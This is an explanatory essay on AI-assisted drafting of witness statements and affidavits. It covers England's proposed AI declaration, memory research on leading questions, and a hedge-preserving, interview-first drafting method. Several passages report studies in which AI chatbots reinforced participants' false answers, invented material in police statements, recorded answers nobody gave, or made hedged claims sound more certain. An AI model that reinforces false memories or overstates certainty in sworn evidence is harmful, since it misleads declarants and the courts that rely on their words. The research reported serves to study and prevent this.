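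All of this is still only a recommendation. On 23 November 2026, Lewis Silkin wrote that it was not in force and that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts, would now consider it. Gowling WLG thought changes might come in the April update to the rules. Until any change takes effect, English witnesses have the own-words rule and the example of *Godwin* to guide them.

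### Which designs could bar the declaration

No court has applied the Council's definitions, so how they would affect any particular drafting tool is a matter of interpretation. The clearest case is a tool that writes the statement. If AI composed the tenant's sentence about 3 March, it generated substantive content, and she could not truthfully sign the declaration. Reading the draft carefully and correcting every mistake would not change this, because the declaration is about what AI did, not whether the result is accurate. SCL, a British society for technology law, gives the example of an employee who has AI turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The facts are his, but the AI may have chosen which events to emphasise or strengthened a causal link, and checking the text for obvious errors would not show whether it had.

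Whether the rule covers rewording is less clear than it was in February, when the proposal expressly included "rephrasing". The final definition is about modifying *substantive* content. If AI changes "My key didn't work" to "my key would not work in the lock", one could argue that the substance is the same and the tenant may sign. But the Council's stated purpose is to have evidence in the witness's own words, and Gowling WLG takes "generated" to cover drafting that AI suggests instead of words that come from the witness, so a cautious tenant would keep her own sentence.

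The designs that help a declarant without writing anything for her depend on the second verb, "influenced". Much turns on how someone builds them:

| Design | Version less likely to count as influence | Version more likely to count |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A lawyer writes a fixed set of open questions for everyone | AI chooses follow-up questions from the declarant's answers |
| Chronological order | The declarant arranges her own paragraphs | AI works out where undated events belong |
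| Flagging a gap | A form has an empty box for the date | AI reads the account and decides what is missing |
| Comparison view | Ordinary software highlights every changed word | AI decides which changes matter and proposes corrections |

Questions generated by AI are the kind of help most likely to be treated as changing the evidence. A leading question such as "What time did your landlord change the lock?" implies that the landlord changed it, and if the tenant repeats that, AI has affected the development of her evidence in just the way the Council feared. An open follow-up such as "What happened when you tried the key?" doesn't suggest an answer, but it may lead her to say more about the key, and the definition is broad enough to include that. Lewis Silkin thinks the definition could cover preparatory work for witness proofing, the interviews in which a lawyer finds out what a witness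 can say. If a lawyer supplies fixed questions, any influence comes from the lawyer.

Lewis Silkin also lists chronological ordering as a sensible use that the definition might conceivably catch. Sorting the tenant's events would take no judgment if she had dated them all, but she said only that the landlord had texted about the rent "before". Placing those messages in order would therefore require a tool to analyze her evidence, which could bar the declaration even if every sentence stayed exactly as she said it.

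Flagging a gap is harder to classify. Suppose AI notices that the tenant gave no date and inserts "[date]", and she then checks her phone and fills in 3 March. The date is hers, and Practice Direction 57AC already allows a lawyer to do much the same by putting a non-leading question in a draft. But AI found her account incomplete and prompted her to add to it, so on a literal reading it affected the statement's development. A sensible rule would allow this, but a witness who wants to be certain she can sign the declaration would be safer using a form with an empty box for the date.

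A comparison view that only highlights changed words carries the least risk because it doesn't choose or propose anything. If the tenant sees that the draft no longer mentions Dana and restores the mention, the tool has helped restore the tenant's own account. But if AI wrote the statement, she could not declare that AI had generated none of it, even if the view showed that the draft was faithful to every detail she gave.

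The Council has recommended that the rules identify activities capable of influencing content. Such rules could settle most of these cases, but how they do so will depend on the committee's wording. If the committee lists "asking questions" without distinguishing open questions from leading ones, the rules will discourage some of the most careful tools as well as the careless ones.

### The dispute over a declaration

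The Bar Council, which represents barristers, supported a declaration in its response to the February consultation. It argued, in a passage quoted by the international law firm CMS, that many AI tools enhance text or make suggestions, so a statement might contain conclusions that the witness "might not have come up with themselves". It wanted witnesses to sign the declaration, as the Council eventually recommended. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, agreed with the February proposals on witness statements. It asked for urgent guidance in the meantime, including a clear explanation of what "producing" a statement with AI means.

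In a response reported in Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers accepted that trial statements should be in the witness's own words and that AI should do no more than correct spelling or grammar. But it objected to a rule requiring a formal declaration and preferred guidance, partly because the documents a witness relies on may themselves be AI-generated. For example, a tenant might quote an AI-written letter from her landlord and then face a challenge because her statement appeared to contain AI text. The association also feared satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about how a party prepared its evidence. Its president called a declaration "overkill" because lawyers are already responsible for what they file.

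That last argument was stronger against the February proposal than against the final recommendation, under which the witness signs. A lawyer who files a misleading statement can lose the right to practise, but a witness has no professional regulator. Careful drafting could address the point about AI-written documents, since quoting an AI-written letter is different from using AI to prepare a statement.

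It is harder to answer the objection that nobody can tell whether a declaration is true. Doughty Street Chambers doubts that software or human readers can reliably identify whether AI was used in a legal document, or how much, without an admission, a clear audit trail or some obvious sign. The Council acknowledged in February that AI was becoming so integrated into legal software that it might soon be hard to tell when someone had used it. *Godwin* began with an admission. Few witnesses will leave evidence like that in *Cornwall Council v M*, another case from 2026. An expert witness in the family court said that she had used AI only for administrative help, but her report still contained AI comments on the drafting, including a remark that the new version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

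Enforcement may therefore fall mainly on honest or careless people. Most English commercial lawyers surveyed before Practice Direction 57AC already thought that courts did not enforce the rules on witness statements, even though a breach of those rules is at least sometimes visible in the statement itself. The best reply is that a declaration can influence people even when a breach would go undetected. A solicitor who knows that the witness must sign the declaration has a reason to ask how the witness prepared her notes, and a witness who has read it knows that she should not paste her account into a chatbot.

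Asking declarants whether an AI tool influenced them is also unreliable, because people do not always notice when a suggestion has changed what they remember. A tenant whose AI tool mentioned the landlord before she did might sincerely declare that it had not influenced her, and be wrong. She could answer more reliably if the declaration asked whether the tool had asked questions, suggested wording or changed the order of her account. A log of the session could then confirm her answer.

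Lewis Silkin worries mainly that the word "influence" will cover too much. If lawyers cannot tell whether using AI to analyse an interview transcript counts as influence, some will stop using it even where it saves money and does no harm. The Council tried to avoid arguments over whether a program was AI, but it may have replaced them with equally difficult arguments over whether the program had an effect. Lawyers may still ask questions, choose the order and write most of the sentences, provided that they stay within the witness's account. This difference in treatment is partly justified, since lawyers have professional duties and, for trial statements under Practice Direction 57AC, must keep a record of the interview. But those safeguards do little for a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer.

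Singapore's courts take a lighter approach, letting people use AI to prepare documents without having to declare it upfront. But they may ask someone who used AI to declare that they followed the courts' guidance. This puts less of a burden on people who aren't asked, but it relies on a judge having some reason to ask.

For now, CMS advises lawyers and witnesses in England not to use AI to prepare any witness statement until there is further guidance. But in May 2026 Garfield AI, a law firm built around an AI system and authorised by the solicitors' regulator, won a small claims trial over a freelancer's unpaid fees. Its system had prepared the witness statements, and a barrister presented the case. CMS notes that the requirements for witness statements are much less strict in small claims. Whether AI can keep writing them for those cases will depend on how the committee frames any new declaration.

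## Taking the account before writing the draft

In interview-first elicitation, a drafting tool records the declarant's own account before it writes any of the statement. A draft-first tool writes a statement from a short request, and the declarant then corrects it. In a form-first design, the declarant fills in boxes that match what the law requires her to prove.

Suppose the tenant types, "I can't get into my flat and I need an affidavit." A draft-first tool might give her the sentence about 3 March and invite her to correct any mistakes. A form-first tool might show her a box labelled "Date landlord changed locks", and she would probably look for a date to enter, even though she doesn't know that the landlord changed them. An interview-first tool would ask her what happened and wait for the answer.

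Writing the draft first is the quickest approach, and it relies on the declarant, who was there, to spot the mistakes. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that she will. In the study, 28 people watched a 36-second silent video of an apparent robbery, waited 15 minutes and then wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used GPT-4 as it came, and 15 used a version that the researchers had told to ask open questions.

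Some participants submitted statements that GPT-4 had written in full. One person using the ordinary version noticed that it had added a voice to the silent scene and got it to make a correction, but was unsure about other details it might have added: "I wasn't too sure, I just didn't know how to correct it." Users of the ordinary version could reject additions such as sound or fire, which were plainly not in the video. They hesitated over the number of people or the colour of someone's clothes, and usually blamed their own memory. A declarant could have the same difficulty with a date in early March that the AI had added.

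The study does not show that guided questions improve memory. On a 50-question test an hour after the writing, both groups averaged just over 24 correct answers, and no group worked without GPT-4. The people who used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly. Its wording might have influenced their view of him, but with 28 participants and several measures, the evidence is weak.

### From the open story to the draft

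An interview-first session for the tenant could run like this:

1. The tool asks for the whole story and does not interrupt. "Please tell me everything you remember about what happened, starting wherever you like. If you're unsure about something, say so." It suggests no words while she types.
2. It asks open follow-up questions that use only her own terms. "You said your key didn't work. Tell me more about that."
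3. It asks specific questions about details that are still missing, one at a time. "What day was this?" She can answer that she doesn't know.
4. It asks whether she remembers anything else.
5. It locks the record, which holds every question and answer. If she remembers something tomorrow, the tool adds a new dated entry and leaves the old ones alone.
6. It writes the draft from the locked record and nothing else.

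The tool asks specific questions late because the declarant might later repeat details from them as her own. If it asks about the landlord before she mentions him, nobody can tell afterwards whether she would have done so unprompted.

Step 4 matters because witnesses rarely report everything the first time. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are two interviews better than one?*, found that a second interview brought out new details with little loss of overall accuracy, even when the first had been thorough. The tenant might remember on the second pass that she also rang the landlord from the street.

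Telling a language model to follow this sequence doesn't ensure that it will. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes a voice interviewer that was instructed to ask one question at a time but asked several in 28.7% of the turns in which it asked anything. It probed an answer more deeply in only 4.9% of its 428 turns. If two questions arrive together, the tenant may answer one and overlook the other, and her silence may then be mistaken for an answer. Ordinary software could help, for example by holding back any message with two question marks.

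### Leading questions

A leading question, under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Appendix to Practice Direction 57AC (Statement of Best Practice)*, is one that suggests the answer the questioner wants, openly or by implication, or that supplies the witness with words or information. Implication does most of the damage in practice, because a question can sound neutral and still carry facts that the tenant never mentioned:

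| Leading question | What it adds | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "When did your landlord change the locks?" | The landlord, the change and a second lock | "What happened with the door?" |
| "So you got home at six?" | A firm time | "You said around six, maybe a bit later. What helps you place the time?" |
| "Did Dana see the locksmith?" | The man's trade | "What did Dana tell you?" |
| "How urgently did you need your medication?" | Urgency | "You said your pills were inside. Tell me more about that." |
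| "Had he been threatening you over the rent?" | A threat | "You said he'd texted you about the rent. Tell me about the texts." |

Closed questions, which allow only a short answer, are not always leading. "Did you try the key more than once?" gives little hint of whether yes or no is the right answer, and it may be a sensible way to clarify something she has already described. The appendix mostly reserves closed questions for clarification and rules out leading questions on important disputed points.

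A tool can also lead the declarant with what it says between questions. If the tenant writes that her key didn't work and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry, your landlord had no right to do that," it has told her that the landlord was responsible and that he broke the law. "Thank you. Please go on" would be safer, though a little cold.

### Why open questions come first

Psychologists distinguish free recall, in which a person is invited to say whatever she remembers, from cued recall, in which the interviewer asks about particular details. Cues bring out more, but the extra material tends to be less reliable. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, interviewed three groups of people about a filmed shop robbery they had watched a week earlier. The groups' average accuracy ranged from 86% to 93% during free recall and from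 71% to 84% during the questions that followed. The questioning may not explain all of that drop, since people tend to report what they remember best first and leave the hard details for later.

A cue can also be wrong. The misinformation effect is people's tendency to report information they met after an event as part of the event. In a classic 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb. Speed estimates differed markedly depending on whether the question used a word such as "hit", "bumped" or "contacted", as *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) recounts. A changed estimate might be a guess that followed the wording and not a changed memory, but the difference hardly matters for a sworn statement,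 because the figure ends up in the document either way.

The Cognitive Interview, which psychologists developed for police in the 1980s, is the best-known method for getting more information from a witness without suggesting answers. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene and report everything, including details that seem trivial. The interviewer may also ask her to go through events in a different order. For the tenant, this could be as simple as asking, "Think back to when you tried your key. Where were you standing, and what could you see and hear?"

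*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) combined 25 years of experiments and found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors compared with ordinary interviews. Witnesses made up details at about the same rate under both methods, and older adults seemed to benefit even more than younger ones. These results confirmed an earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies and nearly 2,500 interviewees, *The cognitive interview* (1999), in which the method raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of incorrect ones by 0.28. The proportion of details that were correct stayed almost the same.

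The small increase in errors matters more here than in a police investigation, because a detective can check a doubtful detail before relying on it, while a declarant swears to it. Horry et al. (2020) studied the Self-Administered Interview, a version that witnesses complete without an interviewer. They suggest that errors increase because people who are asked for everything lower their threshold for what they are willing to report. A drafting tool should therefore invite the tenant to picture the scene, as the interview does, but always let her say that she is unsure, and not treat a longer account as a better one.

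Dando and Adam's main finding is that participants who gave an early account later recalled more correct details. Of the 90 participants, one group gave a short account to a chatbot within ten minutes of the film, another gave one to a person, and the third gave none. A week later, the first two groups recalled an average of 56.7 and 52.5 correct details, against 38.2 for the third. The number of errors did not differ significantly. (The paper's text and table give conflicting results for invented details, so that result is best left aside.) The chatbot seems to have asked prepared questions rather than generating its own, so the experiment is stronger evidence for taking an early account than for using AI to take it. The tenant should probably type what happened while she is still outside the flat, if she can.

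### Chatbots as interviewers

Chan, Loftus and colleagues ran the experiment people most often think of when they worry about AI questioning witnesses. Their 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter were then asked no questions. The rest answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, through an online survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot running on GPT-4.

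One misleading question was about a security camera outside the store, at the spot "where the robbers dropped off the car," although the robbers had come on foot. Because the question is about the camera, the participant may accept that there was a car without thinking about it. Similarly, "When did your landlord change the locks?" is about timing, so a declarant may accept without thinking that the landlord changed them.

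The GPT-4 chatbot also commented on the answers. When a participant agreed about the camera, it confirmed that the camera was there and explained how useful the footage of the car would be. When another wrote, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo," it replied that this did not match the records. That participant later reported a tattoo, although nobody in the video had one.

| Questioning after the video | False memories soon afterwards | One week later |
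|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are each group's average share of the five false details, so 36.4% does not mean that about a third of the people had a false memory. People questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as those who weren't questioned.

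This is an early result from a deliberate worst case. The researchers wrote the misleading questions themselves and told GPT-4 to reinforce wrong answers, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead a tenant. They are more useful for separating two problems, misleading questions and comments that reinforce wrong answers. Misleading questions roughly doubled the rate even in a survey without AI. The chatbot's comments added almost ten percentage points compared with the same questions asked from a script. A tool that asks careful questions but praises or elaborates on each answer fixes only the first problem. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, a 2026 article by forensic psychologists, reports that their ongoing research has found similar harm from AI that validates and elaborates on witnesses' accounts, though they have not published the data.

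Later studies have tested how well AI interviews people when it isn't set up to mislead them. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (2025), either ChatGPT or an untrained adult questioned 78 children aged six to eight about a film they had watched. ChatGPT asked fewer questions and drew out less false information in total, but about as much per question. ChatGPT and the adults drew out similar amounts of correct information. Untrained adults are an easy standard to meet, but a tenant without a lawyer might otherwise have only a friend to help her.

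A follow-up, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), was less encouraging. The AI's questions again brought out more correct details per question, but they also produced more errors about central details, and the researchers advised against letting AI run such interviews alone. Results also depend on the instructions and the model. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (2025) found that GPT-4, with an adapted prompt, used more open invitations than human interviewers and offered fewer ready-made answers. Llama-2, an older open model, did not do as well.

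None of these experiments involved an adult who was preparing evidence for her own case and so had a reason to prefer some answers over others. They suggest that a language model can write open questions, which is easier than conducting a sound interview.

Even a sound interview does not guarantee a faithful draft. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* covers a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, in which officers interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video and AI turned the recordings into witness statements. The officers took the account first, as they should, but the evaluators still found invented material in the AI statements, which were also harder to read than those written by officers.

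### Facts the declarant doesn't know she needs

The main objection to interview-first drafting is that people leave out facts the law requires. The tenant doesn't know what she has to prove, and a judge may refuse her an order because her statement lacks a fact she could easily have supplied. But if the tool asks for that fact, the question may suggest the answer, and she has an incentive to give the answer that helps her.

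Suppose her claim depends partly on whether anyone warned her that she would lose access to the flat, but her account doesn't cover this. "He never gave you any notice, did he?" is a leading question. "Did your landlord give you written notice?" is better, but it uses a legal term that she may misunderstand. She might say no because she assumes text messages don't count, even though one of the rent messages told her to leave.

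A neutral topic prompt names a subject without proposing any fact about it:

> Before you got home that day, did anyone tell you or send you anything about your flat? If so, please tell me about it. If not, or if you don't remember, just say so.

This question doesn't mention a landlord, notice or lock. She can answer with the rent texts, a conversation with Dana or nothing. If she mentions the texts, the tool can ask what they said and leave the court to decide whether they amounted to notice.

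The prompt is still somewhat suggestive. She can tell from it that earlier messages matter, and she may work out that a warning would hurt her case. Being asked may also make her feel that she ought to remember something. Even the plain wording could miss something. She might not think to mention a letter taped to the door, because it isn't something anyone told her or sent her.

A developer can reduce these effects but not eliminate them. The tool should use topic prompts only after the free narrative and ask every tenant about the same topics. It should also keep each prompt next to its answer, so that a reader can see which facts the tenant volunteered. A lawyer could write the prompts in advance, which would also fit the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration more easily than having AI write them. A form-first checklist can show the lawyer which topics to cover, even though its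 boxes make poor opening questions.

The tool must also not treat silence as a no. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), both clinicians and a language model recorded answers on topics that nobody had raised in the interview, and the model did so 2.5 times as often per session. Every such answer was that the patient lacked the characteristic in question, and the model was right 95% of the time. This may be tolerable in a clinic's notes, but in a sworn statement the tenant would be swearing to the tool's guess that she "received no warning." If she doesn't answer a question, the draft needs a visible gap.

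Asking is still better than staying silent, because protecting a tenant's account does her no good if she loses because nobody asked about a warning. A lawyer interviewing her would face the same difficulty. But if the landlord is likely to dispute a point, a judge has good reason to give more weight to what she said about it before the prompt than after it.

### When to bring in the documents

A document can lead a witness as effectively as a question can. The tenant has her rent texts, and her landlord may later produce a locksmith's invoice dated 3 March. If she uploads both before giving her account, the tool could read the invoice and ask, "What do you remember about the locksmith's visit on 3 March?" Any date she then gives may have come from the invoice.

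English practice suggests a rough order for asking what a witness remembers and showing her documents. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' appendix, a witness may refresh her memory only from a document she created or saw while the events were still fresh in her mind. The rent texts would probably qualify if she read them when they arrived, but an invoice she first sees months later would not. On important disputed points, the witness should also say, where practicable, how well she remembered events before looking at the documents.

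The tool should therefore take the tenant's account and lock it before opening any file. It could then ask her to look at her own texts and record anything new as a separate entry: "After reading my messages, I remember that he texted on the Monday." It should show her the landlord's invoice last, and only if she needs to comment on it. Her lawyer can put the invoice before the court without asking her to remember what it says.

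It can be hard to keep track of what a declarant had seen before giving an account. Mills & Reeve's *The new rules for witness statements* (2021) describes a solicitor who took a client's first account three years earlier and has no record of which documents the client had seen by then, or what he remembered before seeing them. Software could log each file as it is opened, so that no one has to reconstruct this later. The log would miss the messages the tenant scrolled through on the bus before she started typing, so once she has finished her free account, the tool should ask what she has already looked at.

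## Keeping how sure the declarant is

After a drafting tool locks the tenant's account, it has to preserve how sure she was as well as what she said happened. If she said "I got home around six, maybe a bit later," changing it to "I got home at six" could make a true statement false.

Suppose a hallway camera shows a man starting work on the door at 6:10. Her own words fit the recording, since she may have got home at 6:20, but the landlord's lawyer could use "at six" to argue that her key must still have worked when she arrived.

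### Four kinds of hedge

A hedge can report how well someone remembers, what limited her view or hearing, how exact a figure is, or how firmly she holds a judgment. The tenant's account already contains "around six" and "I think". Suppose that in answer to open follow-up questions she also says, "As best I recall, he texted on the Monday," and "It was dark on the landing, so I couldn't see if the lock was new." Deleting any of these phrases changes her evidence, and so can replacing it with one that seems to mean the same thing:

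| What the hedge reports | The tenant's words | If the drafter deletes it | A near-synonym that changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of memory | "As best I recall, he texted on the Monday" | She seems to remember the day clearly, so a text dated Tuesday makes her look wrong instead of unsure | "I understand that he texted on the Monday" suggests that someone told her |
| Limits of perception | "It was dark on the landing, so I couldn't see if the lock was new" | "I couldn't tell if the lock was new" suggests that she had a good look at it | "I didn't notice if the lock was new" blames her attention, not the light |
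| Approximation | "around six, maybe a bit later" | "At six" gives a precise time that she never gave | "Shortly after six" rules out 5:55 |
| Tentative judgment | "I think they changed the lock that day" | Her conclusion becomes something she seems to know | "I assume" suggests that she had no particular reason, though she gave one |

Details about what limited the declarant's perception are easy to lose because they often look like scene-setting. When shortening a statement, a tool may drop the fact that the landing was dark, although it explains why the declarant can't describe the lock.

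"I think" is difficult for a different reason, because it can mean more than one thing. "I think he texted on the Monday" probably expresses a weak memory, while "I think they changed the lock that day" expresses a conclusion. Some people also say "I think" out of habit or politeness about things they are sure of. A drafter can't tell which is meant from the words alone and should ask the declarant.

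### "To the best of my recollection"

Some drafters remove the hedges attached to individual facts and replace them with one statement covering the whole document, such as "The above is true to the best of my recollection." This loses most of the doubts the declarant expressed.

The tenant knows her pills were inside, but she doesn't know exactly when she got home. The formula qualifies both statements equally, so a judge can't tell which one she doubts. It also covers only memory, so a judge can't learn from it that the landing was dark or that she worked out for herself when the lock was changed.

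In England and Wales, the formula adds very little to a witness statement. Under the Judiciary's appendix to Practice Direction 57AC, a witness already has a duty to give an honest account of what she believes she recalls, and the statement of truth is already worded in terms of her belief. The appendix also provides that, on important disputed facts, she should if practicable say in her own words how well she recalls "the matters addressed". One sentence at the end can't do that for several matters she remembers to different degrees. The tenant might write, "I clearly remember trying the key. I'm less sure what time it was." The practice direction wouldn't apply to her urgent application, but she could still follow it.

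In the United States, the formula can lead a court to reject a declarant's evidence. When a party asks for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, rule 56 of the federal civil rules requires the supporting affidavits and declarations to rest on personal knowledge. *Todd v. Cameron International Corp*, a federal court ruling, describes how strictly one appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reads that requirement. In Bolen v. Dengel (2003), the Fifth Circuit found an affidavit unsuitable because it rested on "information and belief" and "the best of the affiant's recollection", even though it concerned an agreement that its maker had supposedly signed himself and so should have known about firsthand.

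Other American courts have objected to similar wording. In a Tenth Circuit case (2005), a man claimed personal knowledge of a dispute but verified the facts only "to the best of my knowledge and information". The court cited an earlier decision that courts must disregard "statements of mere belief". In *United States v. Valore* (1993), a court in Maine accepted that a witness was competent to testify about certain documents but faulted his affidavit, partly because he swore to its truth only "to the best of his knowledge". The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2014) found the same problem in a lawyer's oath that copies of documents were true.

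But in 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire accepted a declaration that was "true to the best of my knowledge and belief" as close enough to the wording in section 1746. The risk of adding this phrase therefore depends partly on which court reads the declaration.

Local hedges should be safer, because they limit the doubt to one fact. "Around six" leaves no doubt that the tenant was there. "I think they changed the lock that day" is riskier, since a judge might disregard it as mere belief, but that wouldn't affect her sentences about the key.

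The formula probably does little to protect declarants from a charge of perjury, though some may add it for that reason. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), courts generally define the main federal offence by quoting United States v. Dunnigan, which requires a wilful intent to give false testimony and excludes confusion and mistake. A tenant who honestly misremembers the day of a text lacks that intent with or without the formula. If she knows the day is wrong, she isn't giving the best of her recollection, and adding the formula doesn't make her statement honest. The English test for contempt, which depends on honest belief, leads to much the same result.

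The formula can matter outside criminal law. In Silver Dream v. 3MC (2013), a settlement allowed one side to terminate it if an affidavit turned out to be false. The maker had given the affidavit to the best of their knowledge and memory. The National Law Review reports that the Fifth Circuit upheld a ruling that the termination clause did not apply, so the settlement stood. The formula helped only because the clause depended on whether the affidavit was false.

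### Recording confidence at the first identification

American guidance on eyewitness identification treats a witness's certainty as evidence in itself. Police often show a witness a photo array, which contains photographs of the suspect and several people who look similar. If she picks someone, a court will want to know how sure she was.

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) recommended that police ask a witness how confident she is when she first identifies someone, and write down her answer verbatim. It explained that confidence can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. By the trial, the witness may have learned more about the case, heard the opinions of police or lawyers, and prepared to testify. Her certainty in court may therefore be a poor measure of how well she recognised the face.

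Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates's *Eyewitness Identification* (2017) sets procedures for federal law enforcement to record how confident a witness is, although they create no rights that a defendant can enforce. The officer asks the witness to state her confidence in her own words. If she gives a vague answer, such as "I think it's #4," the officer repeats her phrase and asks, "What do you mean by that?" The officer must either record the session or immediately write down her answer as close to verbatim as possible, along with any relevant gestures. The witness then confirms that the record is accurate.

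That follow-up question suits a drafting tool well. If the tenant says "I think they changed the lock that day," the tool can quote her and ask what she means, whereas "So you're fairly confident?" would be a leading question.

The officer also must not tell the witness that she chose correctly. Yates cites research showing that a remark such as "Good work! You picked the right guy" can make her more confident. Ideally, the officer doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect and so can't give it away. A chatbot's praise for the tenant's evidence could also make the tenant more confident.

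Researchers once doubted whether a witness's confidence revealed much about her accuracy. In 2014, the National Research Council said only that the connection might be stronger at the first identification than at trial, and that it varied with the circumstances. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells later reached a firmer conclusion, that timing matters most and confidence is informative only when the witness first makes the identification, before other influences reach her.

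The tenant doesn't need to give a percentage. Palo Alto University's *Making Determinations About the Accuracy of Eyewitnesses' Identifications of Criminal Suspects* summarises a 2021 article that found both numbers and phrases such as "I'm absolutely sure" informative if police used good procedures. A tool therefore doesn't need to turn her "I think" into "70% sure", a figure she never gave.

This research concerns faces in photographs, and confidence may not predict accuracy as well for the time someone got home. The practice still applies, because the reasons people later become overconfident are not specific to faces. Those reasons give the lawyer another reason to keep the tenant's first answer about the time if the tenant later becomes surer of it. The National Research Council recommends that when a witness identifies someone at trial, jurors hear how confident she was when she first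 identified that person.

### What language models do to qualified claims

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied how language models broaden claims. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles.

The researchers checked whether summaries extended a result from the people studied to people in general, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which presented one study's result as a general fact.

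Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table gives the additional number of summaries that contained one, first when the researchers simply asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
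| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Three of these four models did worse when asked for accuracy, and the researchers don't know why. Human experts' summaries did better. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those the experts wrote for a medical journal's review service.

These results show that models can broaden a claim without deleting its hedge. Many of the overbroad summaries still contained "may" or "suggests". The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

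Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty more directly. They asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had a sixth model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. To check the sixth model's judgments, they gave some of the same pairs to 129 people. Its judgments were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were, although people agreed only weakly with one another.

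Even when asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In one example, a report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences, working from its own last version each time, the share it had made more certain rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. A tool that polishes the tenant's draft whenever she asks for a change could do the same, so it should go back to her locked account each time.

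Better settings and instructions help only partly. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common. Belem and colleagues also told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Larger models didn't reliably solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku.

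A court cannot tell from these results how often a model would alter a tenant's account. Scientific findings are general claims, and a model's training data may include many confident versions of similar ones. The tenant describes one evening that no training text covers. Radiology reports are closer to her account because each describes one patient, and the models did better on them. But radiologists express doubt in standard written phrases rather than informal ones like her "maybe a bit later".

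Summarising speech can remove signs of how sure the speaker was. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small, older model summarise transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. The summaries contained fewer words of certainty and fewer conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that". When a model instead selected relevant sentences and kept their original wording, the use of tentative and certain words did not change significantly, but the model missed many important sentences. This favours a drafting tool that copies the declarant's words rather than summarising them, with a separate check for anything left out.

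### Moving each hedge with its fact

A simple drafting rule is to treat each fact and its hedge as one unit. If the fact goes into the draft, the hedge goes into the same sentence, in the declarant's own words. A tool could apply the rule like this:

1. List every fact in the account beside the exact words the declarant used to qualify it. If she used none, write "none".
2. Copy the fact and its hedge together. If the fact moves to another paragraph, move both.
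3. When joining sentences, check that the hedge still applies only to the fact it came with.
4. If the fact appears again later in the statement, repeat the hedge.
5. If the meaning of a hedge is unclear, ask the declarant about it and record her answer.

For the tenant, the list would begin:

| Fact | Her hedge |
|---|---|
| She got home | "around six, maybe a bit later" (applies to the time only) |
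| Her key didn't work | None |
| It worked that morning | None |
| They changed the lock that day | "I think" |
| Her pills were inside | None |

The draft could then read:

> I got home around six, maybe a bit later. My key didn't work. It had worked that morning, so I think they changed the lock that day. My pills were inside.

This is almost exactly what she said, and the rule gives little reason to change it. What she heard from Dana needs to be treated separately, because it depends on how she knows something as well as how sure she is.

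A draft is most likely to separate a claim from the declarant's doubt about it when it joins sentences. "At around six, I found that they had changed the lock" keeps her doubt about the time but drops her doubt about the lock. "I think my key didn't work because they had changed the lock" keeps "I think" but seems to apply it to whether the key worked, the one thing she tested herself.

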